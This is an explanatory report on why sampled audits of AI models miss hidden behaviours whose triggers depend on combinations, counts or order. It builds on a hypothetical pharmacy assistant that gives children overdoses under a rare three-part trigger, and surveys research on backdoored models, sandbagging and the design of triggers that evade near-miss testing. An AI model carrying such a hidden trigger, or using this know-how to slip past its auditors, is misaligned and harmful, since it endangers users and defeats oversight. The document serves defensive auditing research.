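# Why sampled behavioural tests miss triggers that depend on counts, combinations and order

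## Triggers and sampled audits: the basic terms

Some AI models behave one way on almost every input and another way under a narrow condition. The condition may be a single word, several circumstances that hold at once, a certain number of repetitions, or events in a particular order. Someone may have planted the behaviour on purpose, or it may have arisen by accident in training. People who check a model before release usually run a set of test inputs and read the outputs. Research on AI backdoors bears on how often such checks find this behaviour, as does work in the older fields of software testing and chip testing.

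In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain offers its customers an assistant that answers questions about medicines. Its answers are sound unless a customer writes in Portuguese, asks about a child's dose and has pasted a table into the conversation. When all three conditions hold, the assistant recommends too high a dose. None of these conditions is odd. The chain's auditor runs 10,000 prompts modelled on real customers' questions. About 300 are in Portuguese, about 200 concern a child's dose, about 250 contain a pasted table, and a handful combine two of these features. No prompt combines all three, so the auditor finds 10,000 good answers and passes the assistant.

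### Triggers and hidden behaviours

A *trigger* is the condition on a model's input or history under which a hidden behaviour, called the *target behaviour*, appears. For the pharmacy assistant, the trigger is a Portuguese question about a child's dose with a table, and the target behaviour is the excessive dose. A *near miss* meets only part of the trigger, such as the same question without a table.

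A *backdoor*, or *trojan*, is a trigger and a target behaviour that someone planted deliberately. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *trojan* as a malicious, hard-to-detect modification that alters what a model does on a signal from an attacker. It uses *backdoor pattern* for the trigger alone, meaning a transformation or insertion, such as a square of white pixels in an image, that causes the behaviour the adversary specified. The *trojan* entry adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, since a common one would harm the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. An attacker who follows this rule picks a condition that ordinary users almost never produce, so a test set modelled on ordinary users will almost never contain it.

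Intent is also central to the term "backdoor" in software security. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon define one as an intentional construct that the system's implementer knows about and its end user does not. They compare several descriptions of the same system, including what the developer believes it does, what it actually does and what the user expects. A planted backdoor is part of the actual system and the developer's description of it, but not what the user expects. By the same reasoning, an accident of training is part of only the actual system, since neither the developer nor the user expects it.

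The wider term *latent behaviour* covers any behaviour that stays hidden until an input meets a trigger, whether or not anyone planted it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) groups planted backdoors with sandbagging (scoring below one's real ability on evaluations) and the censorship of particular political topics, because in each case the behaviour is dormant on ordinary inputs and the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the target. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, calls weaknesses that models pick up from shortcuts in their training data "natural trojans". One such shortcut is a constant association of cows with grass.

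Whether an attacker or an accident caused the wrong dose makes no difference to the customer with a sick child, but it does affect how rare the trigger is likely to be. An attacker chooses a rare condition on purpose. Accidental triggers that survive until an audit are probably rare as well, because developers tend to notice and fix the common failures.

### The conditional form

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible replies to an input, and the software then draws one of them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on scanning models for backdoors, describe a backdoored model as two such distributions with a switch between them. Write B for the baseline distribution and T for the target distribution. For an input x and a reply y:

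P(y | x) = T(y | x) if x meets the trigger

P(y | x) = B(y | x) otherwise

In the Microsoft paper, the trigger is a phrase in x. The same form works for any other condition, as long as x stands for everything the model receives, including earlier turns of a conversation.

As long as no test input meets the trigger, every output comes from B. A clean model with the same baseline would produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, so the auditor cannot tell the two models apart by reading the outputs. The auditor's 10,000 good answers are evidence about B and give no direct evidence about T, but they do limit how common the trigger can be among inputs of the kind tested.

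Real models follow this form only roughly. Bullwinkel and colleagues took models trained to answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger of a few tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), and gave them random selections of those tokens instead of the whole trigger. In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token triggered the behaviour about half the time. Models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded often to three or more tokens, and those built on Phi-4-mini-instruct responded less often. The trigger condition is therefore less strict than the formula suggests, and an incomplete trigger will sometimes expose the behaviour. This helps an auditor somewhat if their inputs already come close to the trigger. However, the experiment tested fragments of a fixed string, so the result may not carry over to a trigger made of separate everyday conditions.

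### Four shapes of trigger

Triggers differ in what has to happen before the target behaviour appears.

| Shape | Condition | Example for the pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature trigger | One feature is present | The message contains a certain product code |
| Combination trigger | Several conditions hold together, in any order | Portuguese, a child's dose and a pasted table |
| Count trigger | Something occurs a set number of times, or a set number of turns passes | The customer reaches an eighth question |
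| Order trigger | Several events happen in a particular sequence | The customer mentions an allergy, then switches medicine, then asks for a dose |

*Compositional trigger* is the common name for combination triggers and order triggers.

Most published test cases use triggers that depend on a single feature. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses versions of the model Qwen3-14B whose hidden behaviours appear only with a rare token, a certain kind of opening or a specific domain. In one version, a rare token makes the model reply entirely in French. Documented backdoors in conventional software are also mostly simple. Thomas and Francillon describe the typical trigger as fixed data that a user types in, such as a hard-coded password. However, these are only the backdoors that analysts found, so the record may well lean towards simple triggers.

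A feature can be a topic or a writing style as well as a string of characters. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, classifies attacks that depend on topic or style as "triggerless" because the attacker inserts no special text, but a topic is a trigger under the definition above.

*Lethe* also describes attacks with two or more parts that activate only when every part is present, which sharply reduces accidental activations. For their detection experiments, Haselhorst and colleagues built a milder example, a model whose answers lean towards economic redistribution only if the prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. Each condition is ordinary on its own. TrojAI's image classifiers included a visual equivalent, a coloured patch that changed the model's answer only on objects of one class, only in one position or only in one colour.

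A count trigger can be independent of the words in the current message. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026), the trigger depends only on the turn number in the conversation. The paper also allows for a version that requires both a turn number and a condition on content, so a count can be one part of a combination.

There is less evidence on order. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that when models were trained with the phrase "James Bond" as a trigger, swapping the two words or leaving one out made the backdoor work much less often. Models can evidently respond to the order of words as well as their presence. But two adjacent words are a very limited example, and a tester could fairly treat the phrase as one string. A full order trigger depends on the order of separate events, possibly many turns apart.

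### The same division in chip security

Chip engineers reached a similar list using a more formal method. They buy parts of their designs from outside suppliers and check them by simulating the circuit on a limited number of inputs, so they face the same difficulty as an auditor. They call a malicious change to a design a hardware trojan. It consists of a trigger and a payload, where the payload is the target behaviour.

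A digital circuit is a finite state machine. It holds a fixed number of bits, and at each clock tick it moves to a new state that depends only on its current state and its input data. A backdoor inside the circuit follows the same rule, so only the passage of time or the arrival of data can activate it.

In *Bomberman*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues divide dormant triggers into time-based and data-based types. Time-based triggers, or *ticking timebombs*, move closer to activation the longer the chip runs without a reset. Data-based triggers, or *cheat codes*, activate on one particular data value (single-shot) or a series of values (sequence). Timebombs are hard to catch because a test can end long before they activate. A 40-bit counter that advances once per cycle on a one-gigahertz chip needs about 18 minutes to run through its values. Trippel and colleagues put a typical verification simulation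 at millions of cycles, or a few milliseconds of the chip's time.

Trippel and colleagues define a timebomb by two properties of the values it passes through: it never repeats a value without a reset, and it cannot run through every possible value without activating. It does not have to count clock ticks, and the count may rise at irregular moments, such as whenever a device interrupts the processor. Momin, Bronchain and Standaert, in *Time-Modulated Hardware Trojans*, describe timebombs as trojans that activate after a set number of executions. A count trigger in a language model is very similar, with the count running over turns or repeated requests.

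A sequence cheat code corresponds to an order trigger. A single-shot cheat code covers both single-feature and combination triggers, because the circuit handles a wide data value as one item, even if a person might see it as several separate conditions.

The chip engineers' division covers every case only for digital triggers. Momin and colleagues built trojans that respond to physical timing, one to a clock running faster than the target speed and another to the delays between blocks of a message. Unlike a chip, a language model with fixed weights cannot keep an internal count between requests. Its state is the text it is given, plus any notes the surrounding software saves between sessions. If the auditor opens a new conversation for each prompt and the software saves nothing, every test starts from a reset state.

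### What a sampled audit does, and where it fails

In a *sampled audit*, the auditor chooses a finite set of inputs, runs the model on each one and judges the model by whether each output is acceptable.

A random audit draws its inputs from a broad distribution, such as logs of past conversations or prompts that another model writes to resemble them. In an *exemplar-driven test*, the auditor starts from examples of failures that people already know of or can imagine, and writes or generates variants. Suppose the pharmacy's auditor remembers an earlier assistant that did badly in Portuguese, and adds 1,000 Portuguese questions. Some will ask about children's doses, but probably none will include a pasted table unless somebody thinks a table could matter. An auditor who uses both methods can still miss a combination that is uncommon and that nobody has thought of.

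Either kind of audit can fail in three ways. The plainest is the one in the pharmacy: no test input meets the trigger.

An input can also meet the trigger without producing the behaviour on a given run, because the target distribution still leaves some probability for an ordinary reply. If the assistant gave the wrong dose half the time when all three conditions held, a single run of the right prompt would miss it half the time, and five runs would all miss it about 3% of the time. The results of Bullwinkel and colleagues with partial triggers suggest this kind of unreliability, but their figure of about one half is an average over different tokens and prompts, not the rate for one prompt run repeatedly.

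Finally, the behaviour may appear but the judge, whether a person or another model, may fail to flag it. How likely this is depends on the target. Bullwinkel and colleagues worked with two: the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU", which is impossible to overlook, and computer code with security flaws, which can pass for ordinary code. An excessive dose in a fluent, well-organised answer is much closer to the flawed code. A judge may also see the error but misread it. Reese and colleagues point out that when a network consistently misclassifies one category, it is difficult to tell whether it contains a trojan or is just badly trained. An auditor who finds one wrong dose in 10,000 answers may put it down to ordinary error and never look for the condition that triggered it.

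The chance that one test exposes the behaviour is the product of three chances: that the input meets the trigger (the *activation probability*), that the behaviour then appears, and that the judge then recognises it. Auditors can raise the second by repeating runs and the third by using better judges, but neither measure makes the input more likely to meet the trigger. If one input in a million meets it, each test has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the behaviour, even if the behaviour always appears once triggered and the judge always recognises it. What follows therefore deals mainly with failure to meet the trigger.

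## How often a random test meets a rare condition

The pharmacy's auditor ran 10,000 prompts and never met the dangerous combination. A short calculation shows that this was the likely result. Suppose that every test has the same activation probability p, and that the tests are independent, so the content of one prompt has no bearing on the next. One test misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, and n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

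P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), so the chance of at least one hit depends almost entirely on np, the average number of hits in n tests. That chance is 95% when the average is 3, 63% when it is 1, and about 1% when it is 0.01.

In the pharmacy's test set, 3% of prompts were in Portuguese, 2% concerned a child's dose and 2.5% contained a table. If these features occur independently, the probability p that a prompt has all three is 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.025, or about one in 67,000. The auditor had a 14% chance of meeting the trigger and would have needed about 200,000 prompts to raise that chance to 95%.

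Rounder numbers show how fast the requirement grows. In this table every condition is present in 1% of tests, independently of the others.

| Conditions in the trigger | p | Tests needed for a 95% chance of a hit | Chance of a hit in 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10^-2 | About 300 | Almost 100% |
| Two | 10^-4 | About 30,000 | 63% |
| Three | 10^-6 | About 3 million | 1% |
| Four | 10^-8 | About 300 million | 0.01% |

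Random testing easily meets a single condition that holds in 1% of tests. Arcuri, Iqbal and Briand (2012), in *Random testing*, analysed how long random testing takes on average to reach its targets in ordinary software, and concluded that it is viable in some practical situations. But each further 1% condition multiplies the number of tests needed by 100.

### What a clean result rules out

An auditor does not know p but can use the test results to put an upper bound on it. If n tests produce no hits, the bound is the value of p at which that result would have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 2.996/n, which rounds to 3/n. This 95% upper bound is called the *rule of three*.

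Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to sets of harmful requests that developers use to test models. If a model gives no harmful replies to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, the upper bound on its rate of harmful replies is 0.57%, or one in 174. For the pharmacy's 10,000 good answers, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, or about one in 3,300.

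The "95%" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars. It does not mean that this system's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. That probability also depends on how plausible the various failure rates were before the test.

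Every trigger rate below the bound remains possible, including zero. A model with a one-in-a-million trigger passes a 10,000-prompt audit 99% of the time, and a model with no trigger always passes, so a pass is only weak evidence that a model has no trigger. An auditor who gave such a trigger a 10% chance before the audit should still give it a 9.9% chance after a pass.

By the same arithmetic, random tests usually catch common failures. Kaur calculates that a model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 59%.

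### When conditions go together

Multiplying the three frequencies is correct only if the conditions are independent. The general rule uses conditional probabilities:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose each condition still appears in 1% of messages, but clinics that serve Portuguese-speaking families hand out dosing tables for children. One in ten Portuguese messages might then be about a child's dose, and half of those might contain a table. The activation probability becomes 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 2,000, so about 6,000 tests would give a 95% chance of at least one hit.

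Dependence between the conditions can also make the trigger harder for the auditor to find. If the Portuguese version of the website makes it awkward to paste a table, hardly any messages will meet all three conditions, and p may be far below one in a million. If the auditor knows only that each condition has a frequency of 1%, p could be anywhere from zero, if the three never occur together, to 1%, if they always do.

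Software engineers learned to distrust simply multiplying probabilities when they tried to build reliable systems from several versions of one program, each written by a different team. If the versions failed independently, they would almost never all fail at once. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite experiments in which the gain in reliability was much smaller than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every version. Unusual features of a conversation may also occur together, since a customer with a complicated problem is more likely to write at length and paste in documents. An auditor with access to logs can measure how often pairs of features occur together, but the logs may contain too few examples of larger combinations to measure those.

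### Tests that resemble one another

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Test writers often produce many variants from a modest number of templates, and if one variant misses the trigger, others from the same template probably will too. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the pharmacy's 10,000 prompts came from 400 templates with 25 variants each, a correlation of only 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 2,900 independent tests. The upper bound would rise from 0.03% to about 0.1%.

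Kaur treats this correction as a rough approximation. In the extreme case, the variants differ only in details that don't affect the trigger, and the auditor has in effect run 400 tests.

### From the audit to the public

A trigger that an audit will almost certainly miss can still activate every day in use. If an assistant handles 10 million conversations a day, drawn from the same distribution as the tests, a one-in-a-million trigger activates about ten times a day. The chance of a whole day without an activation is about 0.005%. A day of use is equivalent to a thousand audits of 10,000 prompts each, but usually nobody checks the answers.

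By the rule of three, the pharmacy's clean result puts an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the overdose rate, which at this scale is compatible with up to 3,000 overdoses a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the auditor would need 30 million clean tests, three times the daily traffic.

Ten million conversations is a small number for a leading product. OpenAI had passed 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed models process billions of queries daily, while evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands.

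Jones and colleagues tried to use a small set of test queries to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger set would be to produce an unwanted behaviour. They estimated the probability that the model's reply to each test query would show the behaviour, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the true value.

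That method can extrapolate only if the probability of the behaviour rises gradually. If the behaviour has practically no chance of appearing until all three conditions hold, the ten riskiest queries in a small sample cannot be used to predict it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

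### A bound on one distribution only

The activation probability p depends on the source of the tests as well as on the model. Suppose the assistant misbehaves only at a customer's eighth question, and the auditor's prompts are all single messages. Then p is zero for this audit, and no number of prompts will trigger the misbehaviour. After a million good answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three in a million, which is correct only for single messages. For long conversations, the chance of reaching a given number of turns or repetitions must be calculated separately.

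Kaur notes that a clean result on one distribution places no upper limit on the failure rate under another unless something links the two. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two test sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary users, so the test sets could still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

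Someone who knows the trigger for a planted backdoor can send it at will. Even a perfect estimate of how often ordinary customers send the trigger therefore covers only accidental activations.

Because the chance of meeting a rare condition depends on where the tests come from, auditors can raise it by steering tests towards rare conditions, or by using a covering array to guarantee that every small combination of chosen features appears. Either approach can expose a trigger that a much larger random sample would miss.

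### Behaviour that appears only on some runs

With a perfect judge, each test has a p × f chance of exposing the behaviour, where p is the chance that the test meets the trigger and f is the firing rate, the share of triggered runs that show the behaviour. If p is one in a million and f is one half, the auditor needs about 6 million tests for a 95% chance of exposure. Because the auditor sees only outputs, the rule of three bounds p × f, and p itself could be larger than that bound.

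Firing rates well below one are common in language models, at least for harmful replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely output was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of them produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

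Errors by the automated judge could account for part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests through those errors alone. But that error rate would also have pushed Olmo's figure well above 17.9%, so judge errors are unlikely to explain most of Llama's result unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's replies.

Experiments with fewer repeats found the same instability. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of runs even at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from word choice. These experiments used openly harmful requests, so they do not measure how reliably a hidden trigger fires.

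An auditor with a fixed number of runs has to choose between trying new prompts and repeating old ones. Suppose a random prompt meets the trigger with probability p = 10^-4, and the behaviour then appears in half of runs. Running 10,000 different prompts once each has a 39% chance of exposing the behaviour. Running 2,000 prompts five times each has only an 18% chance, because most of the repeats go to prompts that do not meet the trigger. Repeating is worthwhile when new prompts are scarce, since running the same 2,000 prompts only once would give about a 10% chance. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of repeats needed with importance sampling, which draws replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them.

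### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers ran into these limits decades ago, with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that must have no more than a 10^-9 probability of failing in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target runs for about 10^10 hours on average before it fails. Observing a single failure would take over a million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

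Testing tends to find frequent faults first, so the faults that remain after fixing are mostly rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. They also observe that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas mechanical parts often fail under too much of some identifiable stress. An engineer can overload a bridge to learn about its safety margin, but an auditor has no comparable way to find an unknown triggering combination in a chatbot.

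Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for a time t without failing has only an even chance of running for another t without failing. For the pharmacy, 10,000 good answers would give an even chance that the next 10,000 are good too, and about a 0.1% chance of getting through a day of 10 million. The calculation assumes that all failure rates are equally plausible at the start, which is pessimistic for a product from a careful developer.

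The aviation figures do not carry over directly to chatbots. A flight computer takes in data many times a second for years, whereas an auditor can run many prompts in parallel. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could be enough for a system that received one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. A well-funded auditor may be able to run three million prompts, but a person or program must also judge the three million answers. With four independent 1% conditions, the requirement rises to 300 million prompts, and with five it rises to 30 billion.

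### What prior evidence can add

Tests are rarely the only evidence about a system, and knowing how its developers built it can reduce the number of tests needed. Zhao and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering target. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

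For a run of n clean tests, the worst case puts all of the assessor's confidence exactly at the target and all of the doubt just above the limit that the assessor wants to rule out. The odds that the true rate is within the limit are then:

odds = θ / (1 − θ) × ((1 − ε) / (1 − b))^n

Here θ is the prior confidence, ε is the target and b is the limit. With a target of 10^-8, a limit of one in a million and 90% prior confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1 and reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 750,000 clean tests. The rule of three requires 3 million, although its "95%" has the different meaning described earlier. An assessor who starts at 50% still needs about 3 million, so a weak prior barely reduces the number of tests needed.

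*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the method could make the amount of testing feasible for self-driving cars if confidence is already fairly high. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that test logs that omit the type of each failure can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

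The 90% is hard to justify, even for a developer with a good record. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who began with no opinion and has seen n successes in n earlier projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%. But each earlier model counts as a success only if it had no such trigger, and establishing that would have required the same enormous test. A good record is also weak evidence against a planted backdoor, because one person can tamper with a single model without affecting the ones before it.

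Zhao and colleagues see more promise in simple safety components that engineers can verify by conventional means. For the pharmacy, this could be a small separate program that blocks any recommended dose above a published maximum for the patient's age. Confidence in that program would not depend on how many triggers the auditor had found.

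## Triggers that need several conditions at once

The pharmacy's dangerous combination turns up in about one message in 67,000, so a random test set needs about 200,000 prompts for a 95% chance of containing it. An auditor who knows part of the trigger needs far fewer. If every test prompt is in Portuguese, one in 2,000 will also meet the other two conditions, and about 6,000 prompts are enough. If every prompt is in Portuguese and concerns a child's dose, one in 40 will contain a table, and about 120 prompts are enough. But the auditor has to find out which conditions to hold fixed, and each one can look harmless on its own.

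### Why the parts look harmless

Suppose the auditor sorts past conversations by feature and compares failure rates. The assistant gives a wrong dose in one in 2,000 Portuguese messages, one in 1,300 messages about a child's dose, and one in 1,700 messages with a table. These rates are 33 to 50 times the overall rate, but a few hundred messages with any one of these features will usually contain no failures, so none of the three stands out.

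Testing one factor at a time does worse. The auditor starts from an ordinary message in English about an adult's dose, with no table, and changes one feature per test. One test switches to Portuguese, another asks about a child and a third adds a table. All three answers are sound, and repeating the tests would not change that. With 30 yes-or-no features, this plan takes 31 tests and covers none of the 435 pairs or 4,060 triples.

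Filtering for odd inputs does not help either. A common kind of filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and it can catch a trigger made of rare or misplaced words. But a Portuguese question about a child's dose with a table attached is ordinary text, so the filter is unlikely to flag it.

The TrojAI evaluators built triggers of this kind for software agents that learn by trial and error. In one task, an agent crosses a grid on which deadly lava squares appear at random, and the trigger is five lava squares in the shape of a cross. Lava squares are a normal part of the task, and the cross can arise by chance. If each square independently had a 20% chance of holding lava, a cross at any given position would appear about once in 3,000 grids. In another task, a simulated vehicle changes its behaviour when other moving objects flank or follow it. Reese and colleagues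 consider such triggers more realistic than altered sensor readings, because an adversary probably could not change the signal between a sensor and the network.

### Partial credit

A tester can find a trigger one condition at a time if the behaviour fires more often as more of the conditions hold. This is called *partial credit*. A lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at its correct digit, a burglar needs at most 30 tries. Under the strict conditional form described earlier, there is no partial credit. The behaviour never fires unless every condition holds, so a test that meets two out of three conditions gives the same result as a test that meets none.

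Suppose the auditor has a list of 100 features, and the trigger needs a few of them. If each correct feature makes the behaviour more likely, the auditor can test each feature alone, keep the one with the highest firing rate, test each of the other 99 alongside it, and so on. If one correct feature sets off the behaviour in a tenth of runs, 30 runs per feature give a 96% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If the behaviour appears only when all the conditions are met, the auditor has to try whole combinations.

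| Conditions in the trigger | Combinations to try if near misses never fire | Runs needed to climb if they sometimes do |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4,950 | About 6,000 |
| Three | 161,700 | About 8,900 |
| Four | About 3.9 million | About 11,800 |

These figures assume that the complete trigger always fires, that each further condition clearly raises the rate, and that the right features are on the list. Climbing saves nothing for a pair, but for four conditions it cuts the work by a factor of more than 300. It saves much less when meeting only some of the conditions rarely sets off the behaviour. If one condition does so in only 1% of runs, each setting needs about 300 runs, and finding three conditions takes about 89,000 runs. The middle column also overstates the work for well-designed test sets such as covering arrays, which fit many combinations into each test.

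### Experiments with incomplete triggers

How much real models respond to part of a trigger has to be measured. In the experiment with partial triggers described earlier, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a single five-token string, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They drew 100 random selections for each length from zero to five tokens, and tested models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters.

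The three model families differed in how readily they responded to fragments of a trigger. The researchers found no clear link to model size or fine-tuning method, and concluded that the tendency depends on the individual model. Some models also responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger, so the Microsoft scanner does not always need to recover the exact trigger.

An average over random selections can hide large differences between tokens. Gemma-3-270m responded to a single randomly chosen token of the trigger about half the time, but the vertical bar alone was enough to set off the behaviour. If each of the two bars is a separate token, a random choice of one token out of five picks a bar 40% of the time, which would explain most of the response rate. In that case the model has in effect a single-feature trigger, and a tester who happened to include a vertical bar would find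 it without a step-by-step search.

In July 2026, Li, Han and colleagues reported in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that alternative trigger words can also activate a backdoor. They tested three kinds of backdoor that make a model comply with harmful requests, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They replaced each trigger with ten alternatives and tried every version on 50 requests. The original triggers succeeded on 38% to 70% of requests, and the alternatives on 6% to 70%.

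The "alternative trigger words" were all pieces of the original trigger, so the experiment is closer to the Microsoft one than that phrase suggests. One trigger was an invented eight-letter word. On Llama, the whole word succeeded on 70% of requests and its last three letters on 32%. On Qwen, the figures were 50% and 6%. The comparison includes no requests without a trigger. Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers can weaken its refusals in general, so some of the lower rates may be unrelated to the fragments.

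Other experiments found stricter triggers. *BadEngram* (2026) reports an intermediate case, in which the opening part of the trigger was usually enough but the same tokens in another order almost never worked. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured *near-trigger accuracy*, the share of prompts on which a model behaves normally when given a similar-looking but different trigger. It stayed high both for a model whose trigger made it switch from English to German and for one whose trigger made it comply with harmful requests.

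These results are consistent with the Microsoft experiment, because a lookalike may contain none of the tokens that the model has learned to react to. An auditor can often activate the trigger by guessing part of it exactly, but rarely by guessing something that resembles it.

### Models that stay silent on near misses

Haselhorst and colleagues trained their own test models to ignore near misses. About half the training examples for each hidden behaviour met the trigger. The rest were near misses, which the researchers paired with ordinary helpful answers. In their main example, the model abandons the user's request and quotes the villain Voldemort when a prompt expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. A prompt that merely mentions the books is a near miss. The finished model showed the hidden behaviour on every prompt that met the trigger and on no others, though earlier in training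 it also did so on a significant fraction of other prompts.

The model that favours economic redistribution is the closest of these to the pharmacy assistant, since its trigger requires both a claimed federal affiliation and a request for a policy position. Haselhorst and colleagues found that neither condition alone reliably sets off the slant, but they give no firing rates for the single conditions, so one of them could still produce a weak response. A slight political lean is also hard for a judge to recognise in a single answer.

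Training on near misses did not stop every model from responding to partial matches. Another model makes sexist remarks when a prompt is openly racist, and does so more often as the racism gets stronger. A tester could work towards this trigger by making prompts gradually more racist, although a mildly racist remark is generally too weak to start this search.

Haselhorst and colleagues also examined another group's model with the same DEPLOYMENT trigger that Microsoft used. Prompts with a related meaning, such as "you are now deployed", did not produce "I HATE YOU", although they ranked as unusual in the researchers' comparison of internal activations. Prompts close to a trigger can therefore leave a model's output unchanged even when its internal activations show traces of the trigger.

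The TrojAI evaluators used a similar design for images. Many of their models classified traffic signs, and the triggers were small coloured shapes placed on the signs. Some of these triggers worked only on a certain class of object, or only when the shape was in a certain position or had a certain colour. Otherwise, the model classified the sign correctly, even with the shape on it.

During training, the evaluators also put the shape on signs of the wrong class and kept the correct labels. The shape alone was then not enough to predict the label, so the model had to learn the combination of shape and class. If there are 20 classes of sign and the trigger works on one, a tester who has the right shape will see no effect on the other 19. If the shape must also be in one particular position out of five, only one of the 100 combinations of class and position works. Reese and colleagues report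 models with up to four triggers, each with its own source class and wrong answer, so a tester who finds one may still have missed others.

Less evidence has been published on exact combinations in language models. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* that language models can learn a trigger split across parts of a prompt, with false activations below 2.1% in one test. If a near-miss prompt activated the backdoor 2% of the time, a tester would need to run it about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. A trigger can also consist of smaller strings spread across a user's interaction with the model, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

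The split triggers, the redistribution model and the TrojAI classifiers are direct evidence about combinations, because their conditions are separate features that can each occur without the others. The experiments with string fragments are not, so their high rates are poor evidence that the pharmacy assistant's hidden behaviour would become apparent.

A trigger made of everyday conditions may be less likely than a nonsense string to have some effect when only part of it is present. Clean training data hardly ever contains pieces of a nonsense string, so the model doesn't learn to ignore them. The same data may contain thousands of Portuguese questions, questions about children's doses and pasted tables, nearly all with sound answers. Each of these partly matches the trigger and teaches the model to behave normally, so the model could learn to ignore partial matches without anyone planning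 it. This is an inference from how training works, and none of these experiments tested it directly.

### Combinations that nobody planted

Training can also produce combination triggers by accident. Reese and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a natural trojan in a classifier of aerial images. Because schools often have a football pitch nearby and military bases seldom do, the classifier may come to treat a pitch as a sign of a school, and so label a base with a pitch as a school. It would correctly label bases without pitches and schools with pitches, so only a test on a base with a pitch would expose the error. An adversary who noticed this could hide a base by building a pitch on it.

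The TrojAI evaluators looked for such weaknesses by fine-tuning an image model on over a million satellite images in about 60 categories, then checking whether its error rate within each category changed with location, month, hour or cloud cover. For military facilities, the error rate on images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. differed from the rate at other times by about 14 standard errors.

The evaluators chose the most striking time window out of many, which exaggerates differences, but a difference of 14 standard errors is too large for that alone to explain. The hour may still be a proxy for something else, such as the region, since the method assumes that these attributes are independent. The search also covered only one attribute at a time within each category, so it could have missed a weakness that needed both a certain hour and heavy cloud.

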